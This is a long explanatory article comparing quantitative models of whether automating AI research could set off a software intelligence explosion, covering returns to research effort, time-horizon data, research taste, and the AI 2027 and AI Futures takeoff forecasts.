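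Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued for strong returns to intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to Forethought, he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and expected an intelligence explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds". The argument from evolution is that natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains even though brains use a lot of energy, and that it would have stopped if extra thinking had soon stopped being worth the energy.

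This is reasonable evidence that returns did not collapse between apes and humans. It doesn't show that they stayed constant, because a shrinking benefit can still outweigh its drawbacks. Natural selection also favored survival and reproduction, and a mind much better at both need not have been better at research by the same factor.

Brain size among living people supports a similar conclusion. Redwood Research notes that one standard deviation in brain size, about 12% of volume, goes with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. Twenty successive increases of 12% make a brain roughly ten times as large, so a naive extrapolation gives 6 standard deviations of IQ for a tenfold increase. Greenblatt lowers this to 4 or 5, partly because a brain ten times as large would take ten times as much energy or compute to run, and because age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ. He gives this comparison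 less weight than the record of AI models, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

At that strength of association, brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* treats the rest as a puzzle, because neural network scaling laws imply that a brain-sized system would have to be far larger to perform noticeably better, yet people with similar brain sizes differ greatly in ability. One possible explanation is that humans are at a point where a tiny improvement in underlying prediction brings many new tasks within reach. If so, AI systems that reach the same point might also gain a lot of ability from a slight improvement. The post gives this as one of several explanations and expresses no confidence in any of them.

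### Or worth less?

Better judgement helps researchers learn more from each experiment, but they still have to run experiments. Suppose one experiment in ten at an AI company leads to a useful improvement. A researcher who always picked the useful one would make progress ten times as fast, but couldn't go any faster by getting better at picking. That would require thinking of experiments more informative than any already proposed.

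Waiting time sets a similar limit. If a project consists of a month of thinking and a week of training, a researcher who thinks infinitely fast still needs the week of training. Better judgement can reduce the number of training runs, but each remaining run takes as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making coding about 100 times as fast would speed up software progress only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for results and decide what to try next.

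They nevertheless expect large gains from greater ability. They think shortages of hardware and time would soon cause sharply diminishing returns without better choices of experiment, but they believe AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans. Their reasons are that returns to ability don't seem to diminish sharply near the top of the human range and that humans are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. Both are plausible, but neither justifies a figure as large as 1,000. A gain of that size would mean the best researchers now get at most a thousandth of the possible progress out of their experiments.

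Copies of a single AI also share its blind spots. A company that ran one model might keep making the same mistake, whereas human researchers would still have different ideas even if they were all as good as the company's best. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this effect would slow research to between about 0.3 and 0.95 times the pace it would otherwise have, though they call the estimate a wild guess. At the low end, the slowdown would cancel the entire benefit of raising a company's actual staff to the level of its best researcher.

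Judgement may also become outdated. Another reader of Forethought's paper pointed out that lessons from one scale of AI may fail at 10 or 100 times that scale. A researcher's existing skill would then become less useful as the models improved, and the ability to learn quickly from a few new experiments would matter more. Forethought's single measure of software doesn't distinguish existing skill from the ability to learn. Data on human researchers may not help much either, because those who built up their judgement over a decade did so while the compute for experiments was growing.

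Redwood Research offers Go as a case where ability did not level off near the best humans. Greenblatt thinks the strongest Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. But a Go program can play millions of practice games in an exact simulator and learn each result at once. AI research on a fixed stock of chips has no equivalent. Greenblatt says returns to ability in AI research seem high throughout the human range but could still diminish steeply just beyond it.

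He also suggests that developers could get better evidence before AI systems pass that point by tracking how well the systems turn compute into better algorithms, and how long they take to go from the level of the median employee to that of the best. If this took two years at the normal rate of progress, five more years of progress at that rate would take them a further 2.5 times that distance. The calculation has to allow for any help that AI was already giving. If AI had tripled the pace of progress and the crossing took one calendar year, it would count as three years, and the same five years would cover only 1.7 times the distance.

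## What if no number of weaker researchers can replace a better one?

Forethought measures research effort on a single scale. With λα = 0.3, a researcher who makes progress 100 times as fast as a novice is worth about 4.6 million novices, so a company that hired five million novices would make faster progress than that researcher. To avoid this implausible result, Tadepalli replaced the single scale in October 2026 with a list of tasks, some of which a weaker AI can't do at all.

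### Two ways for AI researchers to improve

In the model, the tasks that make up AI research are divided between a fixed number of people and AI running on a fixed stock of chips. People can do every task, but AI can do only some of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the compute used to run models rather than train them.

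When a model starts writing better code at the same cost, Forethought counts this as a gain in capability, but Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency because the model could already write code. He still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, but only within a task. This narrower assumption is easier to accept, because a large team of ordinary programmers might match one excellent programmer at writing code, even if no number of them could replace the person who decides what to build.

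Research needs all the tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity σ measures how far it does. (Here σ describes substitution between research tasks, not between labour and experiment compute.) If H is the share of tasks that only humans can do, L is human labour and X is AI labour in units of human researchers, research effort is:

R = [(1 − H)^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + H^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

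If AI labour is so scarce that people are more useful helping with the AI's tasks, R is L + X. The table shows research effort at Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, where the effort of the human staff working alone is set to 1.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 80% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 32.5 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 52 | 959 |
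| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 | about 134,000 |

Down the 50% column, AI becomes more efficient but no more capable. Research effort levels off just below 6 because the AI's finished work has to wait for people to do the other half of the tasks, which economists call a Baumol effect. Along the row for 10 units of AI labour, raising capability from 80% to 99% of tasks adds only about a tenth to research effort at the same efficiency. The gain is small because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the total can't exceed the people and the AI labour combined.

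Research effort therefore can't exceed either L + X, which rises with efficiency, or the ceiling in the bottom row, L / H^(1/(1 − σ)), which rises with capability. Tadepalli defines a return for each limit. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Since research effort can't outgrow either limit, the lower return determines whether progress eventually accelerates, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

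This rule applies to the long run. If AI supplies 10 units of labour and does half the tasks, raising its share of tasks to 80% more than doubles research effort, while multiplying AI labour by ten increases research effort by only about a quarter. Capability can therefore matter more at first, even if efficiency eventually stops the loop.

### Efficiency returns of about 1

Like earlier studies, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. But he prefers to measure how efficiently models run, which is more relevant to the loop than how efficiently they are trained.

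His main source is work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and removed the effect of better hardware. The remaining gain was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. Raw prices for a given level of performance fell much faster, 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because developers used extra training to make models cheaper to run.

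The open-weight data cover few models and a short period, so Tadepalli averages them with three estimates of training efficiency. Growth rates in the table are continuously compounded, and the last column divides each by 0.86, his figure for the growth of research staff at leading AI companies.

| Estimate | Weight | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models, from prices | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
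| Training language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The very low estimate comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If that remainder is the only part that could continue on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency returns are far below 1. Without this estimate, the average would give returns of about 1.26.

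With an average of 1.07, even a successful loop would accelerate slowly. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the pace of progress by about 5%.

### Capability returns from the length of tasks

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

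He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The share of work it can automate then depends on how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Among the METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31) once T exceeds four hours. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, each doubling of the horizon beyond four hours automates about 60% of the work that only humans could still do.

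Since 2023 the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a software-only loop would not have, so Tadepalli keeps only the 46% that he attributes to better software. The human-only share of research therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year, which is roughly a threefold reduction. Dividing by 1 − σ converts this into growth of the ceiling, and dividing by the growth of research staff gives the returns:

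capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

(The rounded inputs shown here give 3.47.) The result is well above 1, but three of the inputs have plausible values that would lower it a lot. In METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubles every 196 days. The figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and fitting all 27 tasks longer than one hour gives 0.52. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy. His range goes down to 0, partly because Whitfill and Wu found no sign that labour could replace experiments near the frontier.

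| Horizon doubling time | Tail of task lengths | Returns at σ = 0.61 | Returns at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 1.31 | 3.45 | 1.35 |
| 196 days | 1.31 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 131 days | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 196 days | 0.52 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Any one of the three pessimistic values leaves capability returns above 1, and any two together push them below it.

The time-horizon data are also sparsest for long tasks, where the model relies on them most. The longest task that a person completed under timed conditions took 18.5 hours. METR's suite had 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, but only five of those times came from human attempts. As AI systems improve, more of the work that only humans can do lies in tasks longer than any of these, and the estimate assumes that the same pattern holds for them.

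METR has since added harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present its November results and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cast doubt on the assumption that length is what makes a task hard. For example, a model that can program for a day may be unable to choose which experiment to run next, even if a person could make that choice in an hour.

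Progress on real work may be slower too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, based on data the companies released. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Growth would have to be much slower to change Tadepalli's conclusion on its own. With his other inputs unchanged, capability returns fall to 1 only if the horizon takes about 15 months to double. If σ = 0, a doubling time of about six months is enough.

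### Why 49% isn't a probability

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns exceed 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns exceed 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. The median for capability returns is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for σ and the tail of task lengths extend further down than up.

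The growth rate of efficiency matters far more than any other input. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Different ranges would change the figure. The data come from a period when people did most of the research, and the growth rates cover different years. He measured staff growth mostly from late 2022, but the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The simulation also leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong.

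The percentage of draws with efficiency returns above 1 can stay almost the same while outcomes in the other draws change substantially. He averages the efficiency estimates, so the estimate of 0.09 lowers the average, but almost no draw comes near 0.09 because the simulated range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02. If each draw instead used one of the four sources, chosen in proportion to its weight, efficiency returns would be above 1 in about 57% of draws instead of 56%. But in one draw in six, progress would slow sharply instead of narrowly missing acceleration.

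An explosion in this model also describes what happens in the long run, as technology improves forever. Real software has an effective limit, and in a draw with returns of 1.05, software might reach that limit before progress speeds up noticeably. Tadepalli's advice to policymakers has a similar weakness. He suggests that those who want to slow AI progress could target efficiency first, since lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion at his central estimate. That follows for the long run, but in the early years, when people still do many of the tasks, slowing capability could have a larger effect.

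### What happens when the assumptions change

The most serious omission in Tadepalli's model is experiment compute, since its chips only run AI researchers. The table applies the earlier correction for experiment compute to his figures. It assumes that experiment compute grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's compute spending did, and stays fixed during the loop.

| Labour's share of research effort | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
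|---|---|---|
| 1 (Tadepalli's model) | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| One third | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Efficiency returns exceed 1 only if labour's share is above about 96%. The correction is too large if more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need, or if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. But the central estimate is so close to 1 that even a modest role for experiments would bring it below 1.

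The model also assumes that people always keep some tasks, although their share keeps shrinking, and this assumption works in the opposite direction. If AI took over every task, the ceiling set by human-only work would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition holds in 56% of draws, so allowing for full automation would raise the total only a little. Forethought's calculation starts from full automation, so it needs only one r.

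How Tadepalli treats superhuman judgement could matter more. If an AI system became ten times as good as the best person at choosing experiments, he would count this as a gain in efficiency, because people could already do the task. His model therefore doesn't separately represent an explosion that depends on judgement beyond the human range. His data also miss part of that gain, because they measure how efficiently models reach a score that some model has already reached and leave out work better than any earlier model could produce. True efficiency returns may therefore be higher than 1.07.

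### Low apples and high apples

Tadepalli's tasks recur in every period, as if each new model required the same kinds of work. But many improvements to software can be made only once. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare these improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI agents, which work through a task without supervision, pick quickly but only up to a certain height.

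Suppose the tree has 40 low apples and 60 high ones. Agents that pick all the low apples leave 60, and more agents of the same kind achieve nothing. People who pick 40 apples evenly from the whole tree also leave 60, but 24 of those are low, so agents could still pick them. A law with a single S treats the two trees as identical because the same number of apples is gone. In the apple-picking model, the future depends on which apples remain:

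apples remaining = h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and each kind of effort accounts for how fast that kind of worker picks. The second term stays the same however much agent effort a company adds.

The model implies that each generation of agents produces a burst of progress and then runs out of improvements within its reach. People keep making progress at the same proportional rate as before, but from a better starting point. Progress may still look smooth, because developers release new models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

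Cunningham and Shetty support this picture with evidence from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they shortened the time to match GPT-2 by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, entrants set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method from human researchers, saved 21% in one step. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, mostly by tidying up how the program ran.

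Agents sometimes did better than this. One system made a program for the protein-folding model AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human version. But the specialists who set the task said it used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries and executed it better. From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents at the time could advance a well-studied problem as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agents again wouldn't add another month of progress.

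Later agents may not face the same limit. In the apple-picking model, an explosion is possible if improvements are dense enough just above the agents' current reach that each doubling of their time horizon yields enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. The paper calls this part a proof of concept and doesn't estimate whether the condition holds. The model also assumes that agents are plentiful, so it has no counterpart to Tadepalli's efficiency returns, which are the returns most likely to fall short in his simulation.

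### How many researchers can work at once

Even if all researchers are equally able, there may be a limit to how much adding more of them can speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others. Neither the standard law nor Tadepalli's model has such a limit. In both, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers are already at work.

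Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much parallel effort research can absorb, which rises as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and combine work. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or may not happen. In this model, a historical estimate of r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an estimate above 1 would no longer guarantee one.

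Copies of an AI system can share code, records and context at once, so Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling considerably when it arrives. Nobody knows how fast the ceiling would rise after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

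### Feedback from the rest of the economy

All these limits matter most when software has to improve on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, so software progress doesn't have to outweigh them by itself.

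A simple simulation based on recent AI trends combines full automation of software research with automation of just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that still need people don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's condition on capability. A software loop with returns slightly below 1 might therefore still accelerate once better AI led to better chips or paid for more of them, but the need for factories and investment would delay this.

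## How do models built on capability milestones and research taste work?

In several well-known takeoff forecasts, the modellers name stages that AI has yet to reach and estimate how long it will take to get from one to the next, rather than starting from a measured value of r. These forecasts still account for diminishing returns, but sometimes only through the modellers' judgement of how hard the next stage is to reach. The newer models also include research taste separately in their equations. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

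### A gap measured in effective compute

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in which takeoff starts when AI could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could do all of them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected takeoff to last about three years, and expected AI to be far better than people at nearly all cognitive work within another year.

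The model measures the gap between the two points by how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every job than one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson put this gap at between one and nine orders of magnitude and thought values near four most likely. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year. AI would then cross the gap in four years if it gave no help with research. If its help doubled the pace from the halfway point, the last two orders of magnitude would take one year instead of two, and the whole crossing would take three years.

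There was little evidence for the size of the gap in training compute between AI that could do a fifth of all jobs and AI that could do them all. An earlier comparison with the brain had suggested that a human-level AI might take 10^35 operations to train, while GPT-4 took around 10^24. The gap had to be smaller than these 11 orders of magnitude, since AI in 2023 still seemed far from doing a fifth of all jobs. The brains of more and less able people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 were two orders of magnitude apart, and the difference in ability between them seemed smaller than that between doing a fifth of jobs and doing them all, which suggests a gap of more than two orders of magnitude.

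Davidson's model splits software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, which adds to research effort. The model uses a version of the law of motion to calculate how much that effort improves software. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from the rest, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.67.

Davidson illustrated the effect of diminishing returns with a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that doublings would be 100 times as hard by the time AI could do everything, so each would take 4 million researcher-years. But a developer able to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives a doubling time of about two weeks,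 though Davidson put it at about a month. Progress speeds up in this example because the number of researchers rises 5,000-fold while research productivity falls 100-fold.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) uses the same kind of gap and also models AI's effects on the wider economy, which feed back into AI progress. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median settings give human-level AI in 2034. Davidson's original settings gave about 2040, but recent data on compute and algorithms move his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well what happens after AI has taken over all research, and a scale that runs from 20% to 100% of tasks can't measure further improvement once AI can do them all.

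### Human time divided by a speed-up

In the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years the current human researchers would need to get from each capability milestone to the next without help from AI or growth in training compute. They then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up the work.

The first interval runs from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The coder can do the best human coder's work on AI research, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The researcher can do the best human AI researcher's whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that this interval is zero. If it isn't, their median was four years of human work, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

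They estimated that AI would make software progress 5 times as fast at the start of this interval and 25 times as fast at the end. Four years of human work would take about 10 months at the first speed and 2 months at the second. If the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the interval takes a little under five months. The same calculation gives about two months if the work would have taken people 1.5 years, and about a year if it would have taken them ten.

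The later milestones have much larger speed-ups, 250-fold for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000-fold for superintelligence. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, adds up the estimates of how long the work would take humans alone and gets well over a century. At 250 times normal speed, a century of work takes about five months. The short takeoff in AI 2027 therefore depends on the speed-ups that Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to stages far beyond any existing system.

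Each stage in this method needs two judgements, one about how long people alone would take to reach it and one about how much it would speed up research. Data on past efficiency gains don't constrain either judgement. The forecast used a parameter r to set some of the later human-only times, but the modellers derived r from their own estimate for the first interval, so it can't independently support that estimate. With this r, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all the later doublings together would take 2.3 times as long as the first.

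Amdahl's law, the rule in the critique's title, comes from computing and gives the maximum gain from speeding up one part of a process. If AI does 90% of research instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, research goes only ten times as fast. A 250-fold speed-up requires that the work still done at the old pace originally took less than 0.4% of the time.

The milestone definitions partly address this objection. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at every part of the job, including whichever is hardest to automate, so a hard task should delay the milestone without reducing the speed-up that follows. But any researcher, however skilled, would still have to wait for training runs.

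The team's companion model, which covered the years before the superhuman coder, contained a mistake about diminishing returns. It implied that AI which permanently doubled research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Under the law of motion, the growth rate would double at first and then fall back to its original level as improvements got harder to find. With β = 0.315, software would end up about nine times as good as it would have been without the speedup.

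The team corrected the mistake in its next model. This correction, along with a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all coding, delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years. Other changes, including adding experiment compute as an input, brought the total delay to about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031 with Eli Lifland's median settings.

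### Coding, experiments and taste

The new model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, uses one set of equations for the whole path. METR researcher Thomas Kwa discussed it with the team and posted a summary of how it works.

The equations begin with coding. The modellers extend METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Before that point, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and AI also gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do. A shortage of labour on one task holds back the others, as in Tadepalli's model, but more strongly (σ is about 0.33). The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour to account for the penalty from parallel work, so having a hundred times as many coders is worth about the same as having one team work ten times as fast.

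Coders turn ideas into experiments, which also need chips. The model uses coding labour and experiment compute to calculate experiment throughput, roughly the rate at which the company can run experiments. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between these two inputs is about 0.87. Because this is below 1, throughput approaches a ceiling as coding labour becomes abundant. The modellers are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

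Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so AI's taste is a power of effective compute. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. That average rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, then faster once all research relies on AI's judgement.

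If T is taste and X is experiment throughput, then:

research effort R = T × X

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

This is the law of motion from earlier sections, except that X now includes the penalty for parallel work. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste and so raises R.

The model doesn't have to convert a better researcher into extra copies. More coders raise X only up to its ceiling, and more researchers with the same taste leave average taste unchanged, so no number of researchers with ordinary taste can keep up with AI whose taste keeps improving. Forethought's simulation assumes the opposite, that enough copies can match any gain in capability. The AI Futures team considers the quality of taste a much more natural unit than parallel copies, and expects taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. The team's assumption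 that adding researchers with the same taste doesn't improve overall taste is also extreme, because a thousand researchers with equally good taste would surely find some ideas that one of them would miss.

### When better taste is enough

Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. On a fixed stock of chips, effective compute rises in step with software, so taste grows as S^m. Suppose that AI already does all the research and that coding has stopped adding to throughput, so only taste can improve. Putting S^m in place of research effort gives:

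growth rate of S = constant × S^m × S^(−β) = constant × S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find (m > β). The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β plays the same role as r, with a threshold of 1.

The team reports its results as b, the length of each doubling of AI's research speed-up compared with the one before. Taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of software, and each doubling of software takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last. Therefore:

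b = 2^(β/m − 1)

For the median case, the team calculates 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2. Matching this to the formula gives β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so m/β is about 0.79 and taste alone can't sustain acceleration. Each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the last. Research speed doubles once for every four doublings of software, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last.

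AI 2027's settings gave a b of about 0.7. If the first doubling of research speed takes four months, five doublings (a 32-fold speed-up) take 11 months at b = 0.7 and 30 months at b = 1.2.

### Where m and β come from

Nobody has measured m directly, so the team estimated it from the ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste, and from how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The team based the second input on historical data about how fast AI systems moved through the human range on various other measures.

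With a ratio of 3.7, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An m of 0.248 then implies that AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations of taste for each tenfold increase in effective compute, close to the 1.2 that Greenblatt guessed for professional ability in general. The table shows how the result changes with the ratio if AI keeps gaining standard deviations at this rate and β stays at 0.315.

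| Best researcher's taste, relative to the median | m | m/β | Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.7 (median setting) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% longer |
| 5.3 | 0.32 | 1.0 | the same |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 18% shorter |

The answer changes from slowing to accelerating when the best researchers choose experiments about 5.3 times as well as the median researcher. A researcher's value per experiment is hard to observe, and few people could say with confidence whether the actual ratio is four or six.

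How fast AI moves through the human range matters just as much. Kwa lists this rate first among the inputs that affect the time from automated coding to superintelligence. At a ratio of 3.7, taste alone would sustain acceleration if AI gained about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute instead of 1.35. The team based its estimate mostly on measures of other skills, and AI could improve at those faster or slower than at choosing experiments.

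β depends on the past growth of software and research effort, like the historical estimates of r. With steady growth, a β of 0.315 corresponds to software that improves about three times as fast as research effort rises, in continuously compounded terms. The team calls its estimate fairly aggressive, meaning favourable to fast progress. The estimate also inherits the earlier difficulties with measuring efficiency and effort. If β were 0.25 instead, m and β would be almost equal.

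Kwa also questioned the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Under that assumption, an AI about nine standard deviations above the median would have taste roughly 50 times as good as a median researcher's (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7), and he had no idea whether that was realistic. The modellers replied that taste in their model eventually approaches a limit, so it grows more slowly than an exponential, and that they meant the exponential as an approximation for the human range.

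They had some evidence for that range from a survey of 12 people, which was close to the test Davidson proposed for whether extra ability is worth more near the top of a field. The answers implied almost the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, with a ratio between the two factors of 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed number of researchers. This slightly supports a constant factor among people, though the team advises taking such a small survey with "a huge grain of salt".

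Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability that grows with effective compute. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing the results of earlier ones, so taste should also depend on how many experiments they have seen. Results would accumulate more slowly on fixed hardware, so m might be lower there than the historical data suggest.

### From the equations to a forecast

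The team ran the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges that each forecaster chose. With Lifland's ranges, successive doublings of research speed got faster from taste alone in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, they shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027. (By coincidence, the model also gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median.)

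A run can reach superintelligence quickly without meeting the taste-only condition. In the AI Futures Model, a company's stock of chips keeps growing and automated coding still adds some throughput, so b = 1.2 describes only part of the process. In the slowest runs, improvement fades and superintelligence arrives only after more compute becomes available.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's forecast after judgement |
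|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Kwa reports a median of five years for this step in the model and two years in Lifland's overall view. Much of the final forecast therefore depends on factors outside the model, and someone who gave them less weight could accept all the model's settings and still expect a slower takeoff.

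Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-forecaster, considers the model the best available but trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will begin. In the simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier, partly because the team assumed that coding ability and taste improve at related rates. Kokotajlo particularly doubts this pattern. He suspects that a late start could lead to a very fast takeoff, since companies would have far more chips by then. In December 2025 he wrote that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about input values.

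### Revisions in 2026

The team's forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast in newly tested models, so the forecasters shortened their estimated doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

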